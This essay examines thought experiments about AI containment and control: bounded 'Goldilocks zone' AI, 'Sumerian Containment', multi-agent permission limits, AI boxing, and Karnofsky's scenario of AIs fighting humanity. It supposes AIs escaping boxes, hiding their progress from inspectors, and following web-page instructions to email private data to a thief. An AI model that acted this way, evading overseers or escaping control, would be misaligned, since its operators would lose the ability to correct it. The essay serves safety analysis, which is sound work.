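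More ability can also reduce the danger by changing how everyone else behaves. Rohwer and Rice describe the Hawk-Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. Two animals compete for a resource worth V. A Hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent retreats, while a Dove displays but retreats if its opponent attacks. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the resource or to be injured and lose C. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole resource, and two Doves share it.

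If C is larger than V, the population settles where Hawks and Doves do equally well. If *x* is the share of Hawks, this means that

*x*(V − C)/2 + (1 − *x*)V = (1 − *x*)V/2

which gives *x* = V/C. With V = 10 and C = 20, half of the animals are Hawks, so a quarter of the meetings are fights, and the average cost of injuries is 5 per meeting. Now give every animal deadlier weapons, so that C = 100. Only a tenth of the animals are Hawks once the population settles, one meeting in a hundred is a fight, and the average cost of injuries falls to 1.

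The improvement takes time, though. Just after the animals get their new weapons, half of them are still Hawks, and the average loss rises to 25. So an author who argues that badly armed AIs would often fight over computers can't assume that well-armed AIs would do more damage in the long run, although they might at first.

Karnofsky thinks the situation could be even more dangerous in many ways if people didn't create huge numbers of AIs, because a single AI could make many copies of itself and would have little competition for server space. If AIs became visibly superhuman, governments might shut them down earlier than if they had stayed at a human level. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he doubts that people could rely on them. He points out that people in civil wars and revolutions can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to succeed together.

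### Safe because it lacks the missing ability

If an AI is safe only because it lacks some capability, it stops being safe when it gains that capability. By Earman's principle, its safety is only as genuine as the restriction. The thought experiment therefore needs a restriction that is enforced, or a limit that intelligence can't remove.

*Bounded AI might be viable* proposes limits meant to keep an AI in a "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities". An AI below this zone can't deliver much of the benefit people hope to get from superintelligence, and one above it could cause a catastrophe that nobody could interrupt. The proposal rests on the conjecture that AIs inside the zone could safely provide the main benefits.

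One example is an AI laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs. It has to understand the scientific literature, design experiments and correct faults while they run. It must not be good at persuading people or have the computer skills to copy itself elsewhere. Under the proposal, developers could help impose these limits by leaving politics and society out of the assistant's training data, since drug research doesn't require them. A person or a program without AI would also check every experiment before the assistant could run it.

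*Bounded AI might be viable* mentions a stranger mechanism, though not necessarily seriously, called "Sumerian Containment". Developers would train a scientist AI entirely on texts translated into Sumerian, a language that died out in antiquity. People could read its work only through a less intelligent AI that translates only passages about medical research. To manipulate a person, the scientist AI would first have to trick the translator. If the scientist AI escaped, it would struggle to talk to anyone online, and any Sumerian outside ancient-history websites would look suspicious.

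The scientist doesn't know English because it has never seen any, so it needs data as well as intelligence to learn the language. The internet contains plenty of English. If the scientist got online, it could start learning, and the restriction on its language might end soon after.

The proposal asks how stable the zone is but leaves the question open. An AI might leave the zone by learning or modifying itself, or because people modified it or used it somewhere new. This is essentially the objection to restricted cases. The answer depends partly on how wide the zone is. Suppose, for simplicity, that a single score measures the AI's abilities, with useful work starting at 60 and danger at 80. An AI that starts at 65 and gains half a point a month becomes dangerous after 30 months. If inspectors test it every six months and switch it off when it scores above 75, they will switch it off after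 24 months, at 77. But if danger starts at 67, the AI becomes dangerous after four months, before the first inspection.

The inspectors must also be able to recognise the danger. *Bounded AI might be viable* assumes that, in the riskier part of the zone, the AI's effects would become noticeable before they became unacceptable, and that people could then stop them. This assumption would fail if the AI hid its progress or improved suddenly.

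In early 2025, the proposal also cited the uneven abilities of existing models as somewhat encouraging. OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but couldn't play tic-tac-toe perfectly, even after someone explained how. This was only a starting restriction, because nobody was trying to keep o1 bad at tic-tac-toe. According to the proposal, it isn't clear how long such gaps will last.

Even if a model never gains an ability, a larger system that contains the model might have it. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose using this deliberately, by building teams of specialised agents with limited abilities that can together do things no member could do alone. For example, they would not let any single agent read private data, read untrusted web pages and also communicate freely with outsiders. An agent with all three abilities might read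 a thief's instructions on a web page and email the thief the private data.

Giving the three abilities to three different agents doesn't help if each agent does whatever the others ask. The agent that reads web pages could pass on the thief's instructions, the second could supply the data, and the third could send it. Communication between agents therefore needs limits too, and a team of ten has 45 pairs of agents. If each pair has an independent 99% chance of having the right limits, the chance that all 45 do is about 64%.

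Hyland and colleagues propose permission boundaries and audit trails for these links. They would also limit the agent that assigns the tasks, because with unrestricted access it would become the single powerful AI they wanted to avoid. In a thought experiment about such a team, the author has to show that the team as a whole lacks X, not just that each agent lacks it.

A system that isn't an agent raises fewer problems. *Bounded AI might be viable* gives AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein structures, as an example of a powerful system that won't cause an existential catastrophe by itself. People might build AlphaFold into something more dangerous, but it has no goals in the outside world that an internet connection would serve, so a critic can't argue that it would try to get one.

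### How much the missing ability contributes

Econlib (2014) quotes the philosopher Michael Huemer, who says that thought experiments provide "conceptual controls" that are often impossible in reality, letting us isolate one factor in our minds. An author can imagine the same AI with and without a given capability, keep everything else the same, and compare the danger. The restriction doesn't have to last for this, just as somebody can cover a window for a minute to see how much light it lets in.

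The comparison can mislead if another ability would do the same job. Suppose an AI can contact people by email and telephone, and the chance of serious harm is as follows.

| What the AI can use | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|
| Email and telephone | 10% |
| Telephone only | 9% |
| Email only | 9% |
| Neither | 1% |

Taking away only email reduces the risk by one percentage point, and so does taking away only the telephone. Taking away both reduces it by nine points rather than two, because an AI that loses only one can still use the other.

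Authors can also overestimate the contribution of abilities that are dangerous only together. If an AI could do harm only by designing a virus and persuading a laboratory to make it, removing either ability would remove all the danger. Adding the two reductions would count the same danger twice.

In the table, the AI already has both email and a telephone. If an AI instead has to acquire a replacement, the risk depends on when we measure it. An AI that had only email and lost it might need a month to get a telephone, so the risk would fall to 1% for that month and then return to 9%. Comparing the two figures shows what email contributes today, but it exaggerates the benefit of banning email permanently. A critic who says the AI would find a substitute has a good objection to the claim about a ban, especially if the critic can name the substitute.

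Keeping everything else the same is hard. According to *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity*, Wilkes thought that readers come to different conclusions because they fill in a story's missing background themselves. If an author says that an AI has no internet access, one reader might picture a guarded laboratory and another a laptop with its wireless connection turned off. They may then disagree about how dangerous the AI is even if they agree about the internet restriction.

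Wilkes also posed a dilemma for stories about impossible events. The facts of our world rule the event out, and a world where it could happen may differ from ours in so many ways that we don't know what to say about it. An AI that answers people's questions but can never persuade anyone of anything raises the same problem. People as we know them believe at least some of the answers they get. If they never believed the AI, they would have no use for its answers, so the restriction would remove much more than a talent for persuasion.

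The philosopher Simon Beck replies to Wilkes that a far-fetched case can refute a theory even if it can't support another one. *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* finds this reply inadequate, because Wilkes wanted the background filled in so that readers could tell which factor caused the result. Still, Beck's distinction is useful for AI cases. Karnofsky's story may refute the claim that only a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but it doesn't measure how much more dangerous a superintelligence would be.

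### The most that containment could achieve

One commenter on *isolated ai with no chat whatsoever* defended the sealed computer as an upper bound on containment. A commenter who suggested a lead box under the ocean was told that the purpose was to hear from people who expected an escape, since their arguments "would automatically apply to all weaker boxing techniques". Someone else thought it would be more useful to consider the most secure systems that anyone would have an incentive to build.

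Physicists use extreme cases to set limits on real ones. No real heat engine can be more efficient than the ideal one that Sadi Carnot described in 1824. For an engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvins and gives it off at 300, the limit is 50%, so engineers can reject a design that promises 60% without studying its parts. Likewise, if an AI could escape the most secure box imaginable, nobody should rely on a less secure one.

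However, an argument that an AI could escape one box applies to a seemingly weaker box only if that box leaves open every path the argument uses. For example, one box might allow a weekly visitor but no printer, while another allows a printer but no visitors. Neither is simply stricter than the other, and showing that an AI could escape with the visitor's help doesn't show that it could escape using the printer.

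The AI's motives may also depend on how strict the box is. An AI that can achieve nothing inside its box has little to lose by trying to leave. One that is allowed to answer questions may already be getting what it wants, and might lose that if its operators caught it trying to escape. So an escape from the strict box can show that the AI could leave a looser one, but not that it would try.

The commenter who preferred realistic boxes had a good point, because asking whether an AI could escape from one is useful whatever the answer. If an AI could escape from the most secure box anyone would build, people would have to find another way to make it safe, and if it couldn't, they would have a box they might actually use.

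An extreme case can show what is wrong with a rule even if its restriction would not last. Chris_Leong's overview of LessWrong's debates about hypotheticals summarises an essay that recommends using such cases to check theories and rules of thumb. For instance, anyone who chose boxes by security alone would have to choose the lead box, where the AI is no use to anyone, so that rule fails to account for usefulness.

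In this kind of thought experiment, the author can't simply assume that the restriction lasts, because the question is whether anything could get out. The author has to describe the box and let readers look for a way out.

### Evasion and incoherence

Some people on LessWrong object to "fighting the hypothetical". *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical*, by TimS, asks readers to stop challenging the premises of imaginary cases. According to Chris_Leong, TimS thinks this amounts to saying you would rather talk about something else. TimS doesn't mind that, as long as people realise they are changing the subject.

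Chris_Leong also discusses Scott Alexander's *The Least Convenient Possible World*, which suggests a way to tell whether somebody is avoiding a question. Alexander asked a friend whether a doctor should kill a healthy traveller and use the organs to save ten patients. The friend replied that the traveller's organs wouldn't be compatible. This was biologically sound but didn't answer the moral question, so Alexander asked what the doctor should do in a world where everybody's organs were compatible.

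If someone objects that an AI would acquire X, we can similarly ask whether they would accept the author's conclusion if the AI were guaranteed never to acquire it. If not, they disagree with the author about something else, and it would be better to discuss that. We can also ask the author whether the conclusion would still hold if the AI did acquire X. Karnofsky can say yes. Someone who thinks the drug-research assistant is safe because it can't persuade people has to say no, so they can't accuse the critic of changing the subject.

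Replying "It would get out" evades the question if getting out wouldn't affect the answer. For example, predicting that Emma, the emulated person, will escape doesn't settle whether it is wrong to confine her. But the prediction is relevant if the company says that confining her protects the public.

Some hypotheticals deserve to be rejected because they contradict themselves. In a discussion of *Hypothetical situations are not meant to exist*, a commenter gives the example of doubling a rock's mass while keeping its volume and density constant. If the rock has a mass of 2 kilograms and a volume of one litre, doubling its mass without changing its volume raises its density from 2 to 4 kilograms per litre. Nobody can accept the premise for the sake of argument, because no rock could fit the description.

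Contradictions can be hard to notice, since people can picture impossible things. Wilkes's example is an iron bar floating on water, which is impossible because a solid bar floats only if it is less dense than water, and iron is more than seven times as dense. A thought experiment can give an AI an equally impossible combination of abilities. For instance, it might describe an AI that can write and run any program but can't sort a list of names alphabetically, even though a program can do that.

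A restricted case can also contradict itself by granting every premise of the objection that the restriction would not last. For example, an author might describe an AI that always does whatever will produce the most paperclips. The author adds that an internet connection would increase production, that the AI knows this, and that it could connect at any time with no risk or other downside. If the AI still stays offline forever, it isn't doing what will produce the most paperclips, which contradicts the author's description. The author could fix this by having someone guard the connection, making the AI unaware of it, or giving the AI a different goal.

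Most authors don't say enough to contradict themselves in this way. A critic who claims that the AI would find a flaw in its box, or a person willing to help it, adds to the story. The addition may be very likely, but leaving it out doesn't make the story incoherent. According to *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity*, Wilkes wanted a stricter rule, that a thought experiment must not contradict any current scientific theory. Many restricted AI cases would pass even this test, since no scientific theory implies that every AI eventually gets online. The critic then has to argue that the case is improbable and that this matters to the author's conclusion.

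### A text-only AI

All four uses are possible with an AI that can only output text, which a single operator reads on a screen. X is any other way of acting, such as running programs, sending messages to other people or controlling machines. The author says the AI has none of these today.

The effect of restricting an AI to text depends largely on what the operator does with the text. If the operator copies the AI's programs onto another computer and runs them, the AI hardly needs to run programs itself. An author might estimate that letting the AI run programs would increase the risk of serious harm from 2% to 10%. But if the 2% assumes an operator who only reads, and the real operator runs everything the AI writes, the risk may already be close to 10%. An inspector who checked only the AI's output channel would find nothing wrong, because the AI would still be producing only text.

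| Use of the case | Example of a conclusion | If the AI later gets X | What the author should explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous even without X | The AI could talk the operator into doing serious harm | The conclusion usually still holds | Why X wouldn't remove the AI's reason for doing harm or make people much more careful |
| Safe because it lacks X | The AI can't harm anyone, because it can only write | The conclusion no longer follows | Who keeps the AI limited to text, and what the operator may do with it |
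| How much X contributes | Letting the AI run programs would raise the risk from 2% to 10% | The comparison still holds for the AI as it was | Whether the operator already runs programs for the AI |
| The most that containment could achieve | If text is enough for the AI to get out, a box that allows text and a network won't hold it | Getting X may itself be the escape that the author was looking for | Which paths the AI used, and whether the looser box leaves them open |
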